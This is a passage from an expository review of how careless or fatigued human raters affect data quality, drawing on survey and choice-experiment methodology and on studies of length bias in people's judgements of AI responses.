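Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged almost 94%, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A strict threshold did not make people noticeably more careful, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who completed tasks under the visible 96% threshold, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it.

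These ratings were based on known answers, so workers could not have earned them by agreeing with one another or by always clicking "yes". But the test items were deliberately obvious. One paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker could pass these with a quick glance, so the experiment shows that people looked at the pictures, but not how closely. Similarly, a rater comparing two AI responses could pass a test that pairs a good answer with gibberish and still choose by length on every ordinary pair.

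Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's first few tasks predicted the quality of their later work. For workers who wrote questions and answers, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone would perform at the overall average gave an error of 6.9 points. The researchers concluded that workers find a strategy within their first few tasks and keep to it.

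That conclusion suggests a different origin for shortcuts. A rater might discover in the first hour that nobody objects when they choose the longer response, and go on doing it for months. Their results would show no decline, because they had never rated carefully. Breaks and shorter shifts would not help, but early testing might, if the tests included pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

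### Order and session effects in recent labelling projects

Later, smaller projects have looked for drift in judgements about text, which leave more room for interpretation than judgements about what a photograph shows. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect.

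The researchers suspected that two of the students had gone on "autopilot", giving the same label to one tweet after another. For these two students, the average run of identical labels lengthened from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and long runs became more common. This looks like straightlining, where survey respondents give the same answer to a whole series of questions, but the change is small. If the tweets came in random order and the students labelled every one correctly, runs would average about 1.6 tweets, given how common each label was in the finished dataset. A slightly different mix of tweets could explain some of the increase.

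Agreement may also have fallen because the students labelled the same tweet at different times. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, their agreement was 98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 65. The later batches stretched over weeks because they overlapped with coursework deadlines and the end of term, so tiredness, busy timetables and long gaps all occurred together. Labelling speed did not indicate quality. The students roughly halved the time they spent on each tweet, but most of that change came before agreement fell, and they labelled the tweets they disagreed about as quickly as the rest.

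If the two students did slip into a habit, they didn't share it. A shared habit, such as calling every doubtful tweet neutral, would have raised their agreement rather than lowered it. Checking for a drop in agreement can therefore detect raters who drift apart, but it would miss a habit they have in common.

Hidden repeats provide another check. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators labelled examples as annoying or not, and some examples appeared twice without warning. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeats and the other to 67. Neither drifted significantly towards or away from "annoying". The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work, which fits the idea that people settle into a standard early. The second annotator's rate was flat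 within each of two batches labelled on different days, but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of papers. Comparing only the beginning with the end could have made this change between days look like gradual tiring.

What a person has just read can also shift their judgements. An annotator working on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, they scored the next one as less subjective than they otherwise might have. This is a contrast effect, which can occur without fatigue. The project gave each person the texts in a different random order, which keeps such effects from pushing everyone's scores for the same text in one direction but adds disagreement between annotators.

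Evidence from comparisons of whole texts is thinner. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words a minute and leaves no time for the ratings. The researchers kept the ratings of one unusually fast annotator, partly because this person was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. Removing these ratings also did not skew the overall result. The steady pace shows that the annotator did not start rushing partway through, but someone who used a shortcut from the first pair would also have a steady pace.

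Some projects restrict working hours without waiting for better evidence. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled internet memes in Bangla, had annotators work in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks, and set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day. In a trial phase, annotators had reported that beyond this number their attention faded and they struggled with fine distinctions, especially over sarcasm and offensiveness. These reports support the claim that judgement gets worse with time, but they do not show whether annotators guessed or followed a rule once they could no longer tell two labels apart.

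### Strain and time limits

Raters may be stressed as well as tired. Some people who label data for AI companies spend their days with violent or abusive material, and some prompts in preference work concern suicide or abuse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress of this kind could lead raters to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

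A distressed rater might read every word and sincerely prefer the warmer response. This would not be a shortcut, but it would affect the data in a similar way, by pushing many choices in the same direction. If raters under strain make a fraction f of the choices, and strain raises their chance of picking the warmer response by δ, that response's overall share rises by f × δ. For example, if strain affects a fifth of the choices and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, such as from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce this shift.

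Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation among raters of AI responses.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data from raters. The most direct of its five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing this would require records of who judged what, when, and after how much exposure, which only the companies hold. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little about people who rank responses.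 They also say the hypothesis would be weakened if, for example, preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Working conditions could also encourage shortcuts by leaving workers too little time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union group and the campaign organisation TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Of all those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. A union has an interest in such findings, and the survey covered many kinds of data work, so the percentages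 may not hold for people who compare AI responses. But the complaints fit two of Krosnick's conditions for satisficing, a difficult task and limited ability.

A careful comparison can take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Marking the good and bad passages as well added only 36 seconds, probably because they already had to read both answers closely in order to choose. A rater limited to three minutes for a pair like that would have to skip some of the reading even on the first comparison of the day, before fatigue could set in.

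## What surveys and choice experiments show about careless consistency

A rater who stops reading can guess or follow a rule, and the studies of fatigue seldom recorded which. Psychologists and economists have had to work out how each habit affects their own results. Psychologists judge a questionnaire partly by whether people's answers to different questions agree, so they need to know how careless answers affect that agreement. Economists run choice experiments, in which people choose between goods described on paper, and estimate how much people value each feature from how reliably it affects their choices. Both fields draw conclusions from consistency, as reward modelling does.

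### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Psychologists rarely measure a trait with a single question. To measure conscientiousness, they might ask people how far they agree with five statements about finishing work, keeping promises and so on. They call each statement an item. If all five items reflect the same trait, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha is the usual summary of how closely the items go together. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is

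α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. If the average correlation rises to 0.5, alpha rises to 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. By common rules of thumb, the first figure is just short of acceptable and the second is good. The correlation may have risen because the researcher replaced vague items with clearer ones, or because more people ticked the same box all the way down the page. Alpha is 0.83 either way, but in the second case the questionnaire measures conscientiousness no better than before.

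Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha as their only measure of reliability. *Cronbach's Alpha Under Insufficient Effort Responding* (Carden, Camper and Holtzman, 2019) cites a count of 118 studies in leading American psychology journals, 109 of which did so.

### Guessers usually lower alpha and straightliners usually raise it

Someone who answers at random on a five-point scale is as likely to follow a 5 with a 1 as with another 5. Across a group of such people, answers to different items are uncorrelated, so adding them to a sample of careful respondents weakens the correlations. Straightliners, who give the same answer to every item, have the opposite effect. One may tick 2 all the way down and another 4, so across the group the answer to the first item perfectly predicts the answer to the second. Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity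 of Personality Measure*, treats random responders and straightliners as two types of careless respondent, one that lowers correlations and one that raises them.

Carden and colleagues work out what happens when careful and careless people answer the same questionnaire. In the simplest case, both groups' answers have the same average and spread, so the overall correlation is the average of the groups' correlations, weighted by group size. The table below applies this to the five-item questionnaire. In the last column, careful people's total scores are assumed to have a correlation of 0.40 with something measured separately, such as punctuality at work, and careless people's scores are assumed to have no connection with it.

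| Respondents | Average correlation between items | Alpha | Correlation with punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 20% guess | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 10% guess, 10% straightline | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 20% straightline | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Among the three mixed groups, alpha is highest where the scores are least valid. Straightliners reduce validity more than guessers do because five identical answers can put a person's total far from the middle, while five random answers tend to average out. A researcher who compared only the alphas would prefer the last group to the first, even though its scores have lost more than a quarter of their connection with punctuality.

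A few straightliners can raise alpha even when guessers outnumber them. In one example from Carden and colleagues, 75% of people answer carefully, 20% guess and 5% straightline, and alpha among the careful people is 0.40. Carden and colleagues conclude that alpha must fall because guessers outnumber straightliners by four to one. But they miscalculate 0.2 × 2 as 0.04 instead of 0.4, and with the correct figure alpha rises to 0.44. On these assumptions, alpha rises whenever the straightliners' share of the careless group exceeds the average correlation among careful people's answers. In this example, the share is 0.20 and the correlation is only about 0.12.

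Guessing can also raise alpha if careful people's answers are far from the middle of the scale. On a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, most careful people disagree with every item. People who guess average near the midpoint, so they score higher than most others on every item, and this alone makes the items correlate. Carden and colleagues demonstrate the effect with ten simulated respondents and five items. The six careful respondents' answers averaged about 2, and the four careless respondents' answers averaged about 4. By design, the items were unrelated within each group. Alpha was 0.13 for the careful group, 0.06 for the careless group and 0.87 for all ten together.

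Real tests can show the same pattern. *A clarification of the effects of rapid guessing on coefficient alpha* (2009) reports that random responses tended to inflate reliability estimates on low-stakes tests. Someone who guesses throughout such a test will probably do badly on every part, which would make the parts look related.

Because these effects oppose each other, removing careless respondents may raise alpha, lower it or leave it unchanged. Carden and colleagues cite a thesis by M. E. Wertheimer, who separated random respondents from those who answered in a pattern. Removing the random group tended to raise alpha, while removing the patterned group tended to lower it. Removing both raised it, but by less than removing the random group alone. Braitman, Strowger and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, expected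 that excluding students who failed attention checks would improve alpha in two American studies. Alpha hardly changed, while some correlations between the questionnaires became stronger and others weaker. The effects of the two kinds of carelessness may have cancelled out, or there may have been too few careless students to make a difference.

### Straightlining among Norwegian teenagers

Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, measured straightlining in the LifeOnSoMe survey of pupils aged 16 and over in Bergen, Norway. The survey included 64 consecutive statements about social media, each with five possible answers. They counted anyone who gave the same answer at least 16 times in a row as a straightliner. By this definition, 177 of the 3,285 pupils (5.4%) were straightliners, and the rate was 8.6% among boys and 2.9% among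 girls. The typical straightliner's longest run was 24 identical answers, compared with seven for other pupils.

The researchers calculated alpha separately for the two groups on six topics.

| Topic | Alpha, straightliners | Alpha, other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Negative acts and exclusion | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Unwanted attention | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Subjective overuse | 0.90 | 0.83 |
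| Social obligations | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Source of concern | 0.90 | 0.64 |

By the usual standard, the straightliners supplied the better data on every topic. This is partly true by construction, since Skogen and colleagues chose these pupils for repeating their answers, which makes the answers agree. The size of the gap is still informative, because the three items on social media as a source of concern would look very reliable in a survey of only straightliners and unreliable in a survey of only the other pupils.

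The survey had too few straightliners to distort its overall results. Removing them changed alpha by an average of 0.015 across the six topics, and by no more than 0.05 on any one. A larger share of straightliners would have had a larger effect, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

Some of the straightliners may have answered carefully. A pupil whom nobody has bullied or excluded online can truthfully answer "never" to every item about it. Skogen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate such pupils from those who had stopped reading. They cite an earlier study in which up to 40% of participants straightlined but only about 2% did so in a way that seemed implausible. *Valid vs. Invalid straightlining* shows that, in many common survey formats, better questions can increase straightlining. If every item accurately measures the same attitude, someone with a settled attitude should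 give the same answer each time. Automatically deleting straightliners may therefore remove some of the people with the clearest views.

The straightliners' answers were also related to their mental health, sometimes more strongly than other pupils' answers were. The link between girls' feeling that they used social media too much and their symptoms of anxiety was 0.12 on a standardised scale among those who did not straightline, and 0.38 among the 54 who did. Either genuine feelings or a habit of ticking high or low boxes across sets of questions could explain this. Among boys, the difference sometimes went the other way. For example, each extra point on the scale for negative acts and exclusion was associated with a smaller increase in depression among straightliners than among the others.

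### Why reverse-coded items change the result

A study of Turkish students seems to contradict the Norwegian one, because alpha rose when the researchers removed careless respondents. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) gave 1,112 education students a paper questionnaire with 36 items on sustainable development. An extra item partway through was an instruction to tick "Neutral", and the researchers classed the 126 students (11.3%) who ticked something else as careless.

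| Part of the questionnaire | Reverse-coded items | Alpha, all students | Alpha, careless removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 of 13 | 0.697 | 0.770 |
| Environment | 3 of 14 | 0.784 | 0.843 |
| Society | 0 of 9 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| Whole questionnaire | 6 of 36 | 0.891 | 0.918 |

The careless students answered consistently rather than at random. On the item that told them to tick "Neutral", 122 of the 126 ticked "Agree" or "Strongly agree". Their longest run of identical answers averaged 15, compared with 9 for the other students. Even so, their answers lowered alpha in two parts of the questionnaire.

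Ertuna and colleagues attribute this to the reverse-coded items in those parts. A reverse-coded item describes the opposite of the trait being measured, such as "I leave jobs half done" in a questionnaire about conscientiousness. Before adding up the scores, the researcher flips the answers to these items, so that a 5 becomes a 1. A conscientious person who agrees with "I finish what I start" and disagrees with "I leave jobs half done" then scores high on both. A person who agrees with everything scores high on the first and low on the second, so answers that looked consistent before the flip become inconsistent.

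Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, illustrate the effect on individual scores with an example of ten items, each with four possible answers and half of them reverse-coded. One person is low on the trait, with a true total of 14, and another is high, with a true total of 36. If both answer the reverse-coded items as though they were worded in the same direction as the rest, each scores 25, the midpoint. The reverse-coded items keep the careless pattern from being mistaken for an extreme level of the trait, but they don't recover the person's true score.

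How well this works depends on the balance between the two kinds of item. Among straightliners, two items worded in the same direction have a correlation of +1, and two worded in opposite directions have a correlation of −1 after flipping. Ten items make 45 pairs. If five items are reverse-coded, 25 pairs are opposed and straightliners' average correlation is −0.11. If only two are reverse-coded, 16 pairs are opposed and the average is +0.29, which may still be higher than the correlation among careful people. This fits a result that Carden and colleagues cite from J. L. Huang and others, who compared alpha with and without careless respondents on 30 scales. Careless answers generally lowered alpha but raised it on a section with eight items worded one way and two the other.

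The Turkish results support this explanation less firmly than Ertuna and colleagues suggest. For each item, they also measured how its correlation with the rest of the questionnaire changed after they removed the careless students. It changed by less than 0.05 for every reverse-coded item, but by 0.25 or more for three ordinary items in the economy and environment parts, so much of the improvement in alpha probably came from those three. One of them came straight after the instruction to tick "Neutral", and Ertuna and colleagues suggest that inattention may have carried over to it. That can't explain the other two, which came near the beginning. The average scores on the reverse-coded items did clearly shift, as one would expect if careless students agreed with statements regardless of content.

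Randomizing which response appears on the left similarly makes the choices of a rater who always picks the left-hand response contradict one another. A rater who always picks the longer response would meet the equivalent of a reverse-coded item only in a reversed pair, where the better response is shorter.

### When carelessness passes for validity

Alpha measures only reliability, but some common tests of validity may also fail to expose careless answers. They too rely on correlations between a person's own answers, which carelessness can inflate. Convergent validity means that two measures of the same thing, such as two anxiety questionnaires, agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different things, such as anxiety and honesty, do not agree too closely.

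Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, surveyed university students and members of a paid survey website, half of whom had degrees. They randomly assigned people to formats they expected to differ in difficulty. Difficulty and motivation both affected how much people satisficed. Satisficing in the first part of the study was associated with higher internal consistency and convergent validity in the second part, but with worse discriminant validity. Answers agreed more closely across questions meant to measure the same thing, but also across questions meant to measure different things. If satisficers had understood the questions better, only the first kind of agreement should have increased.

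Hamby and Taylor randomly assigned the format but not satisficing, so people who satisficed may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the results together are what one would expect from a habit that people apply to every question regardless of its content.

Kam tested validity against another person's judgement. Students in 218 pairs of roommates at universities in Shanghai each described their own personality and their roommate's on a six-trait questionnaire. Five extra items specified which answer to tick, and Kam classed the 377 of 436 students who got at least three right as careful. When Kam analysed everyone's answers together, honesty-humility did not appear as a separate trait in either the self-descriptions or the descriptions of roommates. Careless respondents also made distinct traits look more closely related, which matches the loss of discriminant validity that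 Hamby and Taylor found.

The two studies had different results on convergent validity. Kam compared students' descriptions of themselves with their roommates' descriptions of them, and found limited support for the idea that carelessness weakens agreement between the two. A habit of ticking 4 can make a person's answers to two questionnaires agree, but it can't make them agree with a roommate's answers unless the roommate has the same habit. Another person's answers are therefore a better check than the same person's answers to a second questionnaire.

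### The scale parameter in choice experiments

Choice experiments are closer to a rater's task than questionnaires are, because people choose between whole options instead of rating statements one at a time. Economists use them to learn how people value such things as a faster train or a cleaner campground. They describe each option by a few features, called attributes, and ask each person to make a series of choices. Then they usually fit a logit model, which gives each option a value V by multiplying each attribute by a weight and adding up the results. For two options, the probability of choosing A is

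P(A) = exp(μ × V_A) / (exp(μ × V_A) + exp(μ × V_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with μ × V in place of the reward. The scale parameter μ is inversely related to the variance of the random errors in people's choices. If μ doubles, the error variance falls to a quarter. At μ = 0 people choose at random, and as μ grows they pick the option with the higher value more often.

Economists cannot estimate μ and the weights separately from a single set of choices, because the formula contains only their product. As described earlier, a mild preference with small errors produces the same choices as a stronger preference with larger errors.

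This often does little harm in economics, because economists usually want a ratio. If train travellers give a pound a weight of 0.1 and a minute a weight of 0.02, they will pay 20p to save a minute, or £12 to save an hour. Doubling the scale doubles both estimates and leaves the £12 unchanged. Reward modelling uses the product as the margin, so if raters choose more consistently on one kind of comparison than on another, the difference does not cancel out.

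### Do harder choices produce more noise or simpler rules?

If people weigh options less carefully when a choice is complicated, they might make more mistakes, which would lower the estimated scale, or switch to a simpler rule, which would change the weights. Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz, who study consumer choice, looked for both effects.

Swait and Adamowicz (1999; journal version 2001), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, argue that people make more mistakes when choices are complex. They suppose that people have limited mental effort to divide among all their decisions. People put more effort into choosing a dinner than a brand of cola, because a good choice of dinner is worth more to them. With no effort, all the options look the same, and a person facing four options picks the best one a quarter of the time. Effort makes the differences clearer, and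 complexity makes them harder to see. Swait and Adamowicz therefore predict a larger error variance, and so a lower scale, when choices are complex. But they assume that someone who makes no effort chooses at random, as the guessing rater does, which doesn't describe a person who makes almost no effort and always buys the familiar brand.

*Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1997) measures the complexity of a choice by its entropy, a concept from information theory. If π is the probability of choosing each option, entropy is the sum of −π × ln π over all the options. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, and four have 1.39. If one of two options has a 90% chance of being chosen, entropy is 0.33. A choice therefore counts as complex when it has many options or when the options are about equally attractive. Xing calls the second case "hard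 because close". Entropy is less suited to pairs that are "hard because hidden", such as two long answers, one of which contains a serious mistake on its last page.

Swait and Adamowicz studied choices of orange juice, hunting sites, transport, campgrounds and loans. In all five cases, complexity did not change the weights people gave to the options' attributes, but it increased the error variance, making their choices less consistent with one another. On this evidence, people facing complicated choices look as if they have weak preferences, as the theory predicts.

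Their 1997 paper questioned that reading. Its model let people move during an experiment between several unobserved states, each with its own set of weights. In a state where only brand has a nonzero weight, people choose by brand alone. If no weight is zero, they may be weighing every attribute. The data were clearly inconsistent with the hypothesis that complexity had no effect on the weights. As choices became more complex, and as the effort of earlier choices added up, people moved towards a simpler rule.

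The two findings are compatible if people simplify in different ways. For example, travellers might choose repeatedly between a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast one. Half of them take the cheap train and half take the fast one, except for slips in 2% of choices. Each traveller is almost perfectly consistent, but the group chooses each train half the time, so the log-odds are zero. An economist who fitted one set of weights to everyone would conclude that people hardly cared which train they took, or that they chose very carelessly. If all the travellers preferred the cheap train and slipped at the same rate, they would choose it 98% of the time, and the log-odds would be 3.89.

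Simplification therefore makes choices look less noisy if people share a rule or if the economist analyses each person separately, but noisier if people follow different rules and the economist pools their choices. The increased variance that Swait and Adamowicz found in their earlier work was inconsistency between people, so it does not show that each person had begun to choose at random. Neither paper shows that simplification made the pooled choices more consistent, but the arithmetic implies that it would if people shared a rule.

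Complexity may also have different effects at different levels. Swait and Adamowicz cite a proposal by Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin that as choices get harder, people at first put in more effort and so choose better, until the choices become too much for them. They also cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which some people faced with a complex choice put off deciding or chose the default, much as voters did on long ballots.

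### Fatigue in choice experiments

In many choice experiments, each person makes a long series of choices, so economists have also looked for changes over the series. Swait and Adamowicz proposed that people first try out different strategies, then settle on one and apply it, and finally tire and simplify. If tired people make more mistakes, the scale should fall towards the end. Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found such a fall in a 1994 study, which economists often cite as a reason to keep experiments short.

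Andrew Daly, who co-wrote the 1994 study, returned to the question with Stephane Hess and David Hensher in *Not Bored Yet* (2012). They pointed out that the earlier result came from a single data set, and tested for fatigue in several surveys. The scale showed no clear downward trend in any of them, and they concluded that worries about fatigue were possibly overstated.

A steady scale is good evidence that people did not answer more randomly as the survey went on, but weaker evidence that they kept weighing every attribute, because someone who starts considering only one attribute can choose as consistently as before, or more so. The weights are more informative on this point, and Hess and colleagues found that some of them varied between earlier and later choices. But they also found that the model's constants, which capture a pull towards an option regardless of its attributes, such as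 a preference for the first one listed, generally mattered less as the surveys went on. If people had relied more on that sort of shortcut as they tired, the constants should have mattered more.

### Choosing by a single attribute

The most extreme way to simplify a choice is to decide by one attribute alone. Economists call a choice lexicographic when a person ranks the attributes, picks the option that is best on the first, and looks at the second only to break a tie. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter and then by the second. A milder simplification is to ignore one or two attributes and weigh the rest.

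Swait and Adamowicz describe a 1983 experiment in which J. Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher tracked people's eyes as they chose between two options and asked them to explain what they were doing. Some people simplified the choice by leaving out attributes they considered unimportant. Others counted how many attributes favoured each option and ignored the size of the differences, so that a fare £1 lower counted for as much as a journey three hours shorter. They did not seem to simplify mainly when the choice was difficult, which suggests that doing so was routine. An ordinary choice model would not have revealed this, because it assumes that people combine all the information about each option into a single value.

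When people ignore attributes, even the ratios that economists rely on can be wrong. In the earlier example, travellers would pay £12 to save an hour. If 30% of them ignore journey times to save effort, a model that pools everyone's choices may estimate only about £8. A change of scale would cancel out of the ratio because it multiplies every weight equally, but ignoring journey time sets only that weight to zero.

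A lexicographic chooser distorts the estimates more severely. Take a traveller who always picks the cheaper train, apart from a 2% rate of slips, whether it saves £1 or £20. At a saving of £1, the log-odds are 3.89, and a logit model fitted to those choices would give each pound that weight, nearly 40 times the weight in the earlier example. The same weight would imply log-odds of about 78 at a saving of £20, but the traveller's log-odds would still be 3.89 because the traveller considers only which train is cheaper, not how much cheaper it is. If the experiment included only savings of about £1, the rule would be undetectable from the data, and the traveller would appear to have an intense dislike of spending money.

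The traveller may really have such a dislike. Someone with £15 left until payday has a good reason to always take the cheaper train, and someone with a severe allergy isn't being lazy when they choose food by one attribute. These consistent choices do show a strong preference, and an economist who removed them as careless would bias the results towards people who can compromise.

People who weigh every attribute can also appear to choose by only one, if the experiment never offers enough of the others to change their choice. A traveller who would pay £12 to save an hour should refuse to pay £5 to save ten minutes, since ten minutes are worth only £2 to them. If every pair in the experiment is like this one, the traveller will always take the cheaper train, exactly as someone who ignores travel time would. An economist can tell them apart by adding a pair in which the cheaper train saves £1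 but takes five hours longer. The traveller who weighs fares against time will switch to the faster train, while someone who looks only at the fare will not.

Even that pair would not distinguish a traveller who hasn't read the timetable from one who has read it and cannot spare the pound. It does at least target the attribute in question, because the economist wrote the descriptions and knows every fare and journey time. A developer comparing two AI responses can count the words in each, but has no equally simple way to measure how accurate or helpful they are.

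## Evidence that raters of AI responses use shortcuts

Even without a simple measure of quality, researchers can deliberately change a cue, such as by making a response longer or more confident, and see whether people's choices change. If they do, the raters are following the cue, though perhaps for good reasons. Someone who reads every word may like detail, or may be unable to check a confident claim. There is good evidence that raters follow some cues, but much less evidence that inattention is the cause.

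### Lawyers and long documents

In the fullest study of length, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 experienced practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as outlining a reply brief or advising a client about a merger. For each task, an AI model wrote documents at three levels of quality, following instructions that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer comparing documents saw one from each level and chose the better of each pair.

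The lawyers made 1,530 of these choices and picked the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. They took a median of 1.92 minutes per pair, although the instructions allowed up to 20. When they scored documents one at a time against an expert's marking scheme, they took a median of 4.73 minutes per document, and the higher-level document scored higher only 54.2% of the time.

Comparing pairs therefore looks both faster and more accurate, but the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A lawyer who looked only at length would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they used heuristics such as favouring the longer document.

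Not all the lawyers followed that rule, or they would have scored about 99%. Their score of 66.9% could have come from picking the longer document in about a third of pairs and tossing a coin for the rest. It could also have come from conscientious reading, because the researchers deliberately kept the differences in quality subtle. The short median time doesn't show which they did, because each lawyer saw the same three documents in three pairings and could have read slowly for the first pair and needed little time for the last.

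To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return to 300 pairs they had already judged. The excellent document stayed the same, but the AI model wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the old version had 1,200, the new version had about 2,800.

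| Pair | Comparisons | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers then estimated how much of the original preference went with length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then

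50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. The excellent documents had originally beaten chance by 20.3 points, and 13.3 is about 66% of that. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues do not call the 66% a length bias. Good legal work often considers unusual cases and competing readings, which takes space, so length and legal quality may go together. A weaker document with an extra 1,600 words may also contain more useful analysis than the version it replaced, and a careful lawyer would then be right to rate it higher.

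Another weakness of the follow-up is that all 300 pairs had switched lengths, so there is no record of how the same lawyers would have judged the original pairs a second time. If they had lost interest and guessed throughout, they would have chosen the excellent document 50% of the time, and the same equations would have attributed half of the original advantage to length. They actually chose it 43.7% of the time, which is below 50%, but not by much for a sample of 12 people.

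In one respect, the lawyers in the original data do seem to have followed a rule. They did not favour the longer document significantly more often when the difference in length was greater. They chose the higher-level document in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps, and in 65.7% of those where the gap was at least 962 words. A lawyer who valued the extra analysis should have favoured the longer document more strongly as the gap grew, whereas one who noticed only which document was longer would not. Yang and colleagues also think that the direction of the gap may matter more than its size. But very long documents may contain more padding, which would hide the benefit of the extra analysis.

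### Length in short answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The answers studied had a median length of 57 words, which take about 15 seconds to read, so raters had less reason to skim than they would with a long legal document.

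Longer answers got higher ratings even here. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for other features of the text and for which model wrote it. Similarity to the message had the next largest effect, at 3.69 points. These effects are modest, since a person's highest and lowest ratings in the same conversation were typically 52 points apart. Still, people could read an entire answer in 15 seconds, so they had little reason to save time by judging it by its length.

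Some of them probably just liked longer answers. About 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once in their written comments, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Someone using length as an unnoticed shortcut would have no particular reason to ask for more of it. (Telling such a taste from a shortcut takes further checks, which a later section describes.)

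Raters also gave length more weight when the opening message was long or the topic was controversial. They may have sensibly preferred fuller answers where the message needed them, or they may have satisficed more because the responses were harder to judge, as Krosnick's theory predicts.

In PRISM, longer answers may also have been better ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by having an AI model rewrite answers to make them longer and "change nothing else". The model then shortened each longer version, so that both versions in a pair were AI rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers did the same for technical jargon, list formatting and flattery, and compared the results with the scores of four reward models.

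| Altered version | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Full of jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Formatted as a list | About 90% | About 90% |
| Flattering | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |

People usually rejected the padding, although reward models usually preferred it. A reward model's preference for length is therefore poor evidence that raters share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, which recorded other people's choices. Length had much the same relationship with the preferred answers in that sample as in their own experiment. This suggests that training exaggerated some pattern in the data, and makes it less likely that the models learned to favour length from hastier raters.

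The human judges did not share a rule about length either. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the padded pairs that had a clear winner. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time, though these judges could also answer "tie", which makes agreement less likely. Three raters who always chose the longer response would have agreed on nearly every pair, and the padded version would have won.

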